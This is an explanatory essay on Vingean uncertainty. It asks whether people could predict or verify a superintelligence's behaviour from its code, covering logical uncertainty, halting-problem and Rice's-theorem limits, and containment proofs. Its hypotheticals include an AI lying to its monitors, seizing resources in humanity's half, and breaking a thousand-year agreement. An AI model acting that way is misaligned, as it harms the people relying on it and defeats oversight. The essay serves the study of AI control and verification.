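# Vingean Uncertainty and Predicting a Smarter Agent from Its Own Code

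## What is Vingean uncertainty, and what would a reader want from a smarter agent's code?

Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict exactly what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure where its actions will lead. For example, a beginner watching a grandmaster play another beginner can predict who will win without being able to predict the next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and most discussion of it concerns machines that outthink the people who build them. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI much better than any human at every kind of thinking, has made an agreement with people and gives them its own code to reassure them. Vingean uncertainty affects what they could learn from that code.

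In the slides for *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Steve Omohundro (2009) listed technologies that could support social contracts among humans, AIs and hybrids of the two. One was "revealable source code and utility functions" (a utility function is a numerical statement of what an agent wants). The entry is one line long and leaves out who would read the code and how. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence, and promises in exchange to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. To support its promise, it might offer tools and theories for analysing its own inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part in any agreement that depends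 on reading the other party's mind.

The essay *Honorable AI* contains a draft of such an agreement. The AI promises to stop every attempt to build human-level AI for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible. It then leaves with its kind for one half of the universe, and humans keep the other half. In return, people let it act freely in the world and become more capable.

Researchers discuss much smaller deals for the near future. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering money or computing power to an AI that could not be sure of winning a struggle for power, in return for doing its job in good faith or reporting its own misbehaviour. In one trial, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It took the offer more than 75% of the time.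 The experimenters didn't need to read any code because they could watch what the model did. People would have much less to observe before deciding whether to accept a thousand-year promise from a party that nobody can punish.

### From a rejected story to a principle

In 1962, as a high school senior, Vinge set out to write about the first man whose brain was linked directly to a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the part about the experimenters' first subject, a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought it. In *Bookworm, Run!* (1966), the chimpanzee, linked to a powerful computer, escapes from the most secure base in the United States. The general in charge of the base then argues against ever trying the device on a person: "we can't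 outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we."

Vinge never wrote the sequel with a human hero, which he had considered the important story. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge learned from this that a writer can keep a superhuman character offstage, or show one who is still a child, in disguise or, as he added himself, senile. He also came to see a wider problem. He had extrapolated from a technology, as science fiction writers usually do, and the method had failed once the characters became more intelligent than their author.

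In his best-known essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought the whole genre had the same trouble, with writers of technically careful science fiction meeting "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster than its keepers would be "weakly" superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would be better, not just faster. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog would add up to any human insight.

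Yudkowsky turned these remarks into general claims on Arbital, a reference site. *Vinge's Law* gives his literary version: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart. Authors can cheat a little by planting the hero's tools in earlier chapters, or by decreeing that a plausible-sounding plan succeeds. Speed is also easier to fake than depth because, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

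Vinge's Principle is the nonfiction counterpart. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict a chess champion's moves, for example, could play equally well by copying them. The principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to explore completely. A superintelligence has no better move there than the one a child can learn, so a child can predict it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that tic-tac-toe against a human in a real room is no longer a small domain, since the human may be open to bribes or distraction.

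Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind that goes with the principle. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as an observer comes to think a program is more intelligent, the observer becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. The principle covers only the loss of confidence about actions. Yudkowsky adds the claim about outcomes as a reply to people who think humans can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

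Writers don't always distinguish between the names. For example, Arbital's one-line summary of Vinge's Law is about predicting smarter people in general and doesn't mention fiction.

These definitions don't cover the case where the weaker party has the stronger one's code. Arbital comes closest when it says that programmers who write a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A commenter on the page asked whether a person could predict every move by working through the program's computations with pen and paper. The commenter granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and wondered whether the point was only philosophical. It would be a very practical point for people who had a superintelligence's code, since in one sense they would already have everything they needed to know about the agent.

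### Logical uncertainty

Those people would lack the result of a calculation. Not knowing it is called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

The standard illustration is a distant digit of π. A one-line formula for π, together with the rules of arithmetic, fixes every digit, yet most people have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Enough calculation will always produce the answer, and the only other way to find out is to ask someone who has already done it. This differs from not knowing how many coins a stranger has in his pocket, which no amount of thought can settle without looking.

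Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of ignorance. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses this same digit to show why. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then this follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument shows that the probability of a 7 must be zero. Yet someone who has not done the calculation should say about 10%, because there are ten digits and no known reason to favour one.

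Garrabrant and colleagues make sense of that 10% by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner counts as good if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits by betting against those prices. They prove that some algorithm meets this standard. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer treatment, gives two examples relevant to reading code. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each being a 7. If a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, the algorithm learns that too, though it may not be able to predict the next output. These results concern long sequences of questions and don't guarantee that the price of any one sentence will be right by a particular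 time.

Digit 87,653 is also a very easy case, because a laptop can resolve the uncertainty in well under a second. An agent's next action might be as easy to compute, or it might require a computation too large for anyone to run. That depends in part on what sort of thing the agent's code is.

### What counts as code

"Source code" suggests a text that a programmer could read. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* traces this picture in discussions of AI agreements to early writers on AI safety, who often expected advanced systems to rest on a deep understanding of intelligence and so to have fairly elegant designs. AIs "checking each other's source code" then became shorthand for any arrangement in which such systems were transparent to one another. Game theorists had already studied players who submit programs that can read the other players' programs, and such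 programs can be a few lines long.

In current AI systems, by contrast, the part that people write by hand, the instructions for running a neural network, can be short and reveals almost nothing about how the system will behave. The behaviour comes from the weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The code of such an agent therefore has to include the weights, along with any surrounding software and stored memory that affect what it does.

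Leskelä doubts that anyone could learn much by inspecting such a mass of numbers, and compares it to a nervous system. No human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, let alone what it will be trying to do in an hour. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a complete wiring diagram, years of effort at emulation had mostly failed. The worm is a slightly unfair comparison, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas someone with a network's weights has every connection strength to full precision and can run the whole network. The salamander example is closer to the real difficulty of predicting behavior from a complete description.

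Even complete code does not determine an agent's actions, because they also depend on inputs, many of which do not exist yet. For the thousand-year agreement, these inputs include whatever other people, laboratories and machines do in that time. As with the coins in the pocket, the reader cannot remove this part of their ignorance by studying the code. Arbital makes a similar point about an agent that designs its own successor. The agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, what state it will be in or what it will do.

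A language model usually computes a probability for every candidate next word and then draws one at random, so two runs on the same input can differ from the first word and produce quite different text. A reader who did all the arithmetic correctly would know the probability of each word but not which one was drawn, unless the disclosure also included the random numbers.

The agent may also rewrite itself. Omohundro's slides take it for granted that AIs will want to improve themselves, and the agreement in *Honorable AI* explicitly permits it. In principle this changes nothing, since today's code together with all future inputs and random draws determines tomorrow's code. In practice it means that someone reading a young AI's code has to foresee a different and more capable agent, which Yudkowsky and Soares think looks far harder than finding out whether the young one is sincere. (Whether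 the code on the table is the code actually running is a separate problem again.)

### Four things a reader might want

If *f* is the agent's code, *x* is everything it has taken in so far, and *r* is the random draws, then its action is *f*(*x*, *r*). Suppose an AI has accepted the terms in *Honorable AI* and has since become far more capable than any human, and people now have access to *f*.

A reader might want to know the agent's exact choice, which is the value of *f*(*x*, *r*) for one particular *x* and *r*. For example, if the agent discovers a hidden laboratory building a forbidden AI in the third year, the reader might want to know whether it will cut the power, buy the building, or write to the director. Vinge's Principle is about only this item on the reader's list.

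Or they might settle for the probability of a kind of choice, such as the agent lying, in any words, when human monitors ask what it did about the laboratory. This probability is the share of possible inputs and random draws that lead to a lie, weighted by how likely each input is, and the code does not contain those likelihoods. A small probability can also mislead. If the chance of a lie is one in a million on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one lie over a million occasions is about 63%.

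The outcome, meaning whether people hold their half of the universe when the thousand years are up, is a separate question. It depends on *f* and on how the world responds to it. The agent could keep every term and people could still lose their half to a third party, or it could break a term in the second century and do no lasting harm. Vingean uncertainty leaves an observer more confident about outcomes, but this is confidence that the agent will get what it is aiming for. It reassures the people in the agreement only if they also know the agent's aim.

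Last, they might want a guarantee that holds for every action the agent might take. For example, they might want to know that for all *x* and all *r*, *f*(*x*, *r*) is never an action that seizes resources in the human half. Establishing this would not require predicting any of the agent's actions or knowing how likely any situation is, because the statement covers every case. It is also demanding, because a single input on which the agent seizes something would make it false, even if that input is so unlikely that it hardly affects the probability of a seizure.

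## Why can a smarter agent's results be easier to predict than its choices?

Vinge's Principle rests on the argument that a perfect predictor could simply imitate the agent. Arbital uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If you could name Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play that move yourself, and you would then play as well as Deep Blue.
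2. You cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
3. So there are positions in which you cannot name Deep Blue's move.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction for superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy's claim is that nobody can predict all of them "precisely and consistently", even knowing the system's ultimate goals. Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

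Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his further conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. Deep Blue's designers couldn't predict its moves, but they could be certain that every move would be legal, because the program chose only among legal moves. Establishing that a superintelligence will never seize anything in the human half of the universe is much harder, but the proof doesn't show that it can't be done.

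### How much the argument rules out

The argument rules out perfect prediction, but not very good prediction. Suppose you guess each of Deep Blue's moves correctly 98% of the time, and your errors are independent. The chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and you make fewer than one mistake per game on average. Deep Blue could still be far stronger than you, since the few moves you miss may be the ones that win its games. The argument therefore limits how well you would play by following your own predictions, but does little to limit how often those predictions are right. Only experiments can show how often weaker predictors are right.

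Predictions can also be right most of the time and still be of little use. If an agent lies to its monitors 2% of the time, someone who always predicts honesty is right 98% of the time but misses every lie.

In some positions the argument doesn't apply. A player whose king is in check may have only one legal move, and when one grandmaster captures the other's queen, a beginner can usually see that the other will capture back if possible. The argument also doesn't apply to small games that the reader knows how to play perfectly. In 2007 computers worked out the result of checkers under perfect play, but this doesn't help someone who has never seen the solution. Even in tic-tac-toe, a child who has mastered the game knows how it will end but not which square a perfect player will take first, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides then play well.

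The argument also treats players as simply stronger or weaker, but real players judge some kinds of position better than others. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has a rating of about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that beginners judge better than Stockfish does. In these "fortresses", one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A person sees at once that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates the side with more pieces as clearly winning until its search reaches the draw that the rules declare after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Someone who trusted Stockfish's judgment of who is winning because it is stronger than any human would predict the wrong result.

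### Working through the code by hand

Someone who is bad at chess can still name every move a chess program will make if an accomplice at a computer relays the moves through a hidden earpiece. Arbital excludes this with the phrase "without machine aid". Using pen and paper seems less like cheating, though, so the commenter who proposed it had a point.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who examined one position per second, without sleeping, would need over 1,100 years to work out the program's next move, but could then play it. Given enough time, a person can therefore play as well as Deep Blue, so step 2 of the argument is false. The same commenter on Arbital concluded that Deep Blue is faster than people but not more intelligent, and that Vinge's Principle applies to it only when time is limited.

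Whether speed counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. The argument works either way if step 2 mentions resources: if you would play worse than the agent when given a certain amount of time and computing power, that amount is not enough for you to name all of its moves. Vingean uncertainty therefore depends on the observer as much as on the agent. In *Vingean Agency*, an essay on the AI forum LessWrong, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow it down only by asking what would serve her goals. If Bob later understands more than Alice, or can calculate more, he can predict her behaviour directly without thinking about her goals.

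Bob may still prefer to think about her goals because it takes less thought. The essay's author, for example, understands how ants find the food in a house but mostly just assumes that they will find it, which is easier and gives the same answer. A commenter compares this to predicting that a helium balloon will rise. One could add up the forces from every molecule that hits the balloon, or use the fact that helium is lighter than air.

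People who had a superintelligence's code would be limited by computing power. With a computer as powerful as the agent's own, they could run the code to see how it would respond to any situation they could fully describe to it. With a weaker computer, they would need a method that takes less computation, and theorems in computer science limit when such a method exists. But they might be able to predict where the agent's actions lead without computing the actions.

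### RandomBlue

A forecast of where an agent's actions lead doesn't have to be built from forecasts of the actions, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every move it could make. You can do this honestly however little you know about chess. If there are 20 legal moves, for example, you can give each of them 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, chooses each move by drawing at random from your probabilities for Deep Blue, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and if you are a reasonable player and RandomBlue is drawing from 20 equally likely moves, you expect to beat RandomBlue easily.

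A simpler game shows where the difference comes from. On each turn there are two moves, A and B, and exactly one of them wins the turn. You can't work out which, but you give A a 70% chance. The agent always knows which move wins and plays it, so you expect it to play A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. An imitator picks its move at random with those same probabilities, so you expect the same from it. The table gives the probability of each combination of the move played and the move that wins.

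| | A is the winning move | B is the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 70% | 0% |
| Agent plays B | 0% | 30% |
| Imitator plays A | 49% | 21% |
| Imitator plays B | 21% | 9% |

Both players play A 70% of the time. But the agent wins every turn, while the imitator wins only when its random draw matches the winning move, which has probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Over ten turns, if your uncertainty is the same on each and the turns are independent, the agent is certain to win all ten, while the imitator's chance of doing so is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If you played A every time, your chance would be 2.8%. The players' results differ because the agent's move depends on which move wins and the imitator's doesn't, and a list of move probabilities leaves out that difference.

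The gap exists only because of logical uncertainty. If you could calculate which move wins, you would give it a probability of 100%, and the imitator would play as well as the agent. Yudkowsky's original version of this player, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), drew its moves from his own guesses about Kasparov. A commenter suggested drawing them from Kasparov's guesses about himself instead. The commenter thought this player would be a formidable opponent, and that it would be no different from Kasparov if he were good enough to solve chess.

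Yudkowsky remarked that his random player would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. Another commenter objected that if Yudkowsky was sure Kasparov would never play a move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and the random player would never make it either. The objection is right about moves that the forecaster can recognise as dreadful. But a weak player can't always tell a terrible move from a brilliant one, and has to leave some probability on both. Even if only 2% of the probability falls on blunders at each turn, the random player has a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

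### What a surprising move means

Suppose Deep Blue has an obvious move that you think would give it a 60% chance of winning, but it gives up its queen instead, which you thought would leave it with a 10% chance. Deep Blue chose the sacrifice because it calculated that this was better than every alternative. Unless you were badly wrong about the obvious move, the sacrifice must give it more than a 60% chance, so your position is worse than you thought. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so if it gives up its queen in the same position, you still have good reason to think the move is bad. Its chance of winning drops to about 10%, and you can expect a shorter game.

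This reasoning is weaker when all of Deep Blue's alternatives are bad. If its position is already lost, even the best move might give it very little chance of winning, and you can infer less from a strange one.

*Meaning and Agency* (2023), another LessWrong essay, calls the difference between the two cases "endorsement". Roughly, you endorse someone's choices if you would adopt them as your own once you learned what they were. In the two-move game, you should switch from A to B if you learn that the agent has chosen B, but not if you learn that the imitator has.

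Kasparov seems to have once mistaken a random move for a deep one. Near the end of the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that puzzled him. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the program's designers later explained that a glitch had stopped it from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. Kasparov won that game, and the engineers fixed the bug before the next. But Andy Boyd of the University of Houston relates that the writer Nate Silver argues Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Deep Blue won two of the remaining five games and drew three, though nobody can know how much that one move contributed.

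Kasparov had asked for the computer's detailed logs, but IBM released them only after retiring the machine. The logs could have helped him even without making him better at predicting its moves. He needed to know whether the program had chosen that move because it rated the move highly, which is a much narrower question than what it would play next.

### What predicting an outcome requires

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore can't be about particular moves, and amounts to a prediction that Kasparov will win.

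He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but because he knows the friend is going to the airport, he is confident they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started. Ordinary shortcuts in prediction, by contrast, work for the middle of a process as well as the end. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, the same simple rule gives the face it will show after 37 minutes and after 100.

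Several readers thought this was less remarkable than Yudkowsky made it sound. One pointed out that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another said that a thermostat set to 20°C has a predictable effect on a room, though you would need to know the weather to say when the heating will switch on.

The idea behind RandomBlue helps sort these cases. If you replaced each bounce of the pinball with a random draw from your own probabilities, the ball would still fall into the hole, so the outcome does follow from the steps. If you replaced the thermostat's switching with random draws, the heating would be off on some of the coldest nights. Like Kasparov, the thermostat responds to facts you don't have, but it isn't smarter than the person whose house it heats. Predictable results from unpredictable steps are a sign that something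 is steering, which doesn't require much intelligence.

The prediction that the friend will reach the airport depends on the friend wanting to get there, planning well enough, and knowing the city. To predict an unfamiliar agent's results in the same way, we need to know its goal, have evidence of its competence, and know enough about the domain to judge whether that competence will apply there.

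In chess, evidence of competence is easy to get, because a player has a record of wins against opponents of known strength. Impressions of competence are less reliable than such a record. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI models estimated the chance that an agent built on the same underlying model would complete a task, such as fixing a software bug, and their estimates were too high.

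A good record may also not transfer to new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical example. An AI chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. Observers know how every kind of patient has responded so far, with treatment 1 working for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which changes their blood pressure. The AI's choice will depend on its internal model of how blood pressure affects the disease, and two models fit all the past data perfectly. Under the first model, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%.

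Observers can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, so they can't predict what it will prescribe. They can't be sure of the outcome either. If the first model is true and the AI has learned the second, it will choose the treatment that works for 20% of patients, even though it aims to help as many as possible. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out a particular choice in new conditions, and this tends to be easier if the conditions were already common in the data. In principle, observers could also learn which model the AI has from its code, if they could find the model there.

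Chess makes predicting a smarter agent's results look easier than it is, because its rules are fixed and define what counts as winning. We also know some of the world's rules, so we can make some predictions about any agent, however capable. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. For example, what we know of chemistry makes it very unlikely that even a superintelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Physics is much less useful for predicting whether it could talk a particular official into handing over a password.

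### Strategies that nobody thought of

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program playing a novice is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, where the novice can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. It might be worse at the task overall but still surprise them by searching among strategies they rarely consider.

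In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the surfaces would make sense to them, but a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

If this person trusted whoever made the drawing, they could still predict that the house would be cool. They would have much more trouble predicting the side effects, and could not have guessed that the gases in many early air conditioners would damage a layer of the atmosphere they had never heard of. Knowing an agent's goal helps us predict what the goal covers, but an agreement with a superintelligence would have to protect many things that its goal might not mention. Listing forbidden actions in advance has a similar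 weakness, since nobody can list a strategy they have never imagined.

How far this applies to superintelligence is uncertain. People who argue for strong uncontainability cite poorly understood domains, especially human psychology. They also cite history, since people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although the two populations were biologically the same. People who argue against it cite domains where the rules seem well established, such as the chemistry of lead and gold. So an agent that is easy to contain in chemistry could still be very hard to contain in conversation.

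### Not knowing what the agent wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also quoted by Yampolskiy, thought that people might be able to predict a world run by superintelligences in some detail. Advanced technology would let the superintelligences arrange the world to suit their values, which might come from the people who created them. Predicting the future would then largely mean finding out what those people value. But this works only if the creators succeed in passing on their values.

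Nobody yet knows how to check that they have. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorems don't determine which function. They apply equally to an agent that wants to keep its promises and one that wants the whole universe. According to the same paper, a theory able to predict an AI's effective utility function from its training would "be an important advance in AI safety".

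Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. Even if nobody could tell what it was for, its metal pipes and superconducting cables would suggest that it was built to move materials and energy efficiently. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so one can expect a capable agent to gather it whatever its final goal is, which is often called instrumental convergence. This prediction would do little to reassure anyone who had agreed to split the universe with a superintelligence, since the superintelligence would gather energy whether or not it meant to keep the agreement.

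It is also much harder to learn from an agent's actions without knowing its goal. In *Vingean Agency*, if Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably on the left. If he knew where everything was but not what she wanted, he could learn something about her goal from the turn. If he knew neither, he would learn very little. Suppose a superintelligence had promised to leave the human half alone, then started building something there that nobody understood. A person who was sure it meant to keep the agreement could take this as a clever way of protecting them, while a person who was sure it meant to break it should be alarmed. Someone who was unsure might not be able to tell from the construction which of them was right.

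People who are unsure what a superintelligence wants may be worse off the more capable it is. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it wants to keep the agreement and a 10% chance that it wants their half too. For simplicity, assume they can lose their half only if the superintelligence tries to take it and succeeds. Their chance of keeping their half is 95% if it would succeed half the time, but falls to 90% if it is capable enough to always succeed.

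## What do theorems say about the cost of predicting a program from its code?

Anyone with a program's code can find out what it will do by running it. Computation theorists study whether a quicker method works for every program. Their oldest result is about whether a program will ever finish, which sounds easier to predict.

Some programs stop with an answer and others run forever. A program that tests one number after another for a counterexample to a conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Computer scientists call the task of determining this the halting problem. Running the program gives you the answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, you have learned very little, since it might still stop later.

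A very short program can run for a long time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that uses a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The machine's whole code is a table with ten entries, and it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. At the time, about 40 machines of the same size seemed to run forever, but nobody could prove it. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024. People were able to solve the halting problem for these machines one by one, even though it has no general solution.

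Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result from stopping to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never outputs an instruction to seize resources in the human half" is such a property, so no method can decide for every possible agent whether that guarantee holds.

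The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this is little help, because safety depends on what a system does and not on its source code. But a fact about the code can settle a fact about the behaviour. If a program's last step doubles whatever whole number it is about to print, a reader can tell from that step alone that the program will never print an odd number.

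### Whether anyone could contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof supposes that a checker can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first, sealed off from the world, and then does something known to harm people. The second program harms people exactly when the first one halts, so the checker could solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

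This is a sound proof about a checker for all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that harming humans is among the operations it can perform. It doesn't follow that it would act on whatever it simulated. The number-doubling program could simulate any program before its last step and still never print an odd number. The main difficulty in applying this example to a superintelligence is that harm is harder to define than oddness.

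Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability result but draw a much more hopeful conclusion from it. Designers can start from parts they have proved to behave well and combine them in ways they have proved to preserve that behaviour, so they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can also require that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network already does, since it performs a fixed number of operations and then produces its output. If its input is always *L* bits long, one could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs.

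Trying every input is infeasible in practice, since an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, already allows roughly 10³⁰¹ possibilities. Melo and colleagues note that a decidable question may still be intractable, and that a system can always halt and still be misaligned. They also point out that the guarantee of halting is easy to lose. A language model that always finishes its reply can become part of an agent that calls it endlessly, unless the designers add a safeguard such as a step limit.

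Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of using only programs that people can analyse. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. They may be right about what people will want to build. But computability theory doesn't show that a useful agent has to be unanalysable, and many programs in general-purpose languages are easy to analyse.

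Gumbau Mezquita has a different objection to Melo and colleagues. A verified finite machine may still rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell for every system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is a serious concern for the agreement in *Honorable AI*, which lets the AI become more capable for a thousand years. But the theorem again rules out only an algorithm that works for every system. Designers could build an agent that adopts a change only if it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some of the agent's generality, and nobody knows how much would be lost.

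### Prediction with a deadline

An agent in the world usually has to act by a deadline, which makes its choice decidable, since you can run its code until then and see what it has chosen. A short proof shows that no general method can get the answer in fewer steps. The proof starts by counting an agent's silence at the deadline as a "no" and setting the deadline at a million steps.

1. Suppose there is a fast predictor. Given the code of any program and an input, it reports within 900,000 steps whether the program will answer yes or no by the deadline.
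2. Write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code as its input. Contrary runs the predictor to find out what that program would answer if its input were its own code. Then Contrary gives the opposite answer.
3. Contrary needs at most 900,000 steps for the predictor, plus, say, a few thousand to set it up and reverse the result. So it always answers before the deadline.
4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the predictor reports that Contrary will answer yes, Contrary answers no. If the predictor reports no, Contrary answers yes. The predictor is wrong either way, so there is no such predictor.

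Giving a program its own code is ordinary. Programmers routinely use a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, to compile its own source code. The gap between 900,000 and a million matters because Contrary needs time left over to reverse the answer. The argument therefore rules out predictors that are clearly faster than the programs they predict, but not ones that take about as long.

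Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because if you list every program against every input in a table, Contrary reverses the entries on the diagonal. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the method in 1965 to prove that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. In their version, the deadline is a function *T* that grows with the length of the input, and a problem that no program can solve within *T* steps can be solved in roughly *T*² steps.

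In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to anything that makes decisions, including a dog choosing whether to fight or flee and a phone's operating system. He assumed that a computer can simulate the laws of physics, and therefore any physical process of deciding. It follows that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves take. Lloyd thinks this is why people feel free even if physics determines their choices, since in general they can't know what they will decide without going through the process of deciding.

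### What follows for a particular agent

The diagonal argument proves only that predicting a program sometimes takes at least as much computation as running it. Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in "on average" at least as much computation as we do. The argument doesn't establish this, because it constructs one hard-to-predict program for each predictor and doesn't show how common such programs are. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that a machine able to reproduce the output of every program has to simulate most of them step by step, but they haven't been able to prove this or settle on the right way to state it.

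Lloyd himself was an easy decider to predict. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would, well before he did, and she didn't need to simulate his brain. This is consistent with the theorem because her method only had to work for her husband at that restaurant.

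Contrary defeats the predictor inside it, but a second predictor could have Contrary's answer stored in a table. In fact, for any yes-or-no question about any agent, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer immediately. The difficulty is knowing which one to trust. So the theorem tells a person with a superintelligence's code that no method is guaranteed to predict every agent with less computation than running its code. It doesn't follow that this particular superintelligence's next choice takes a lot of computation to predict.

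The theorem also measures time in steps rather than seconds, so a reader with a faster computer than the agent's could still run the code and learn the decision first.

A single wrong answer does not refute a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes. According to Lloyd, any given method must still fail some fraction of the time, but successively better methods can reduce that fraction. The theorem therefore allows for a predictor that is nearly always right about the agents people actually build. If programs like Contrary are rare among those agents, a fast method might do very well.

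### Predictions that the agent never sees

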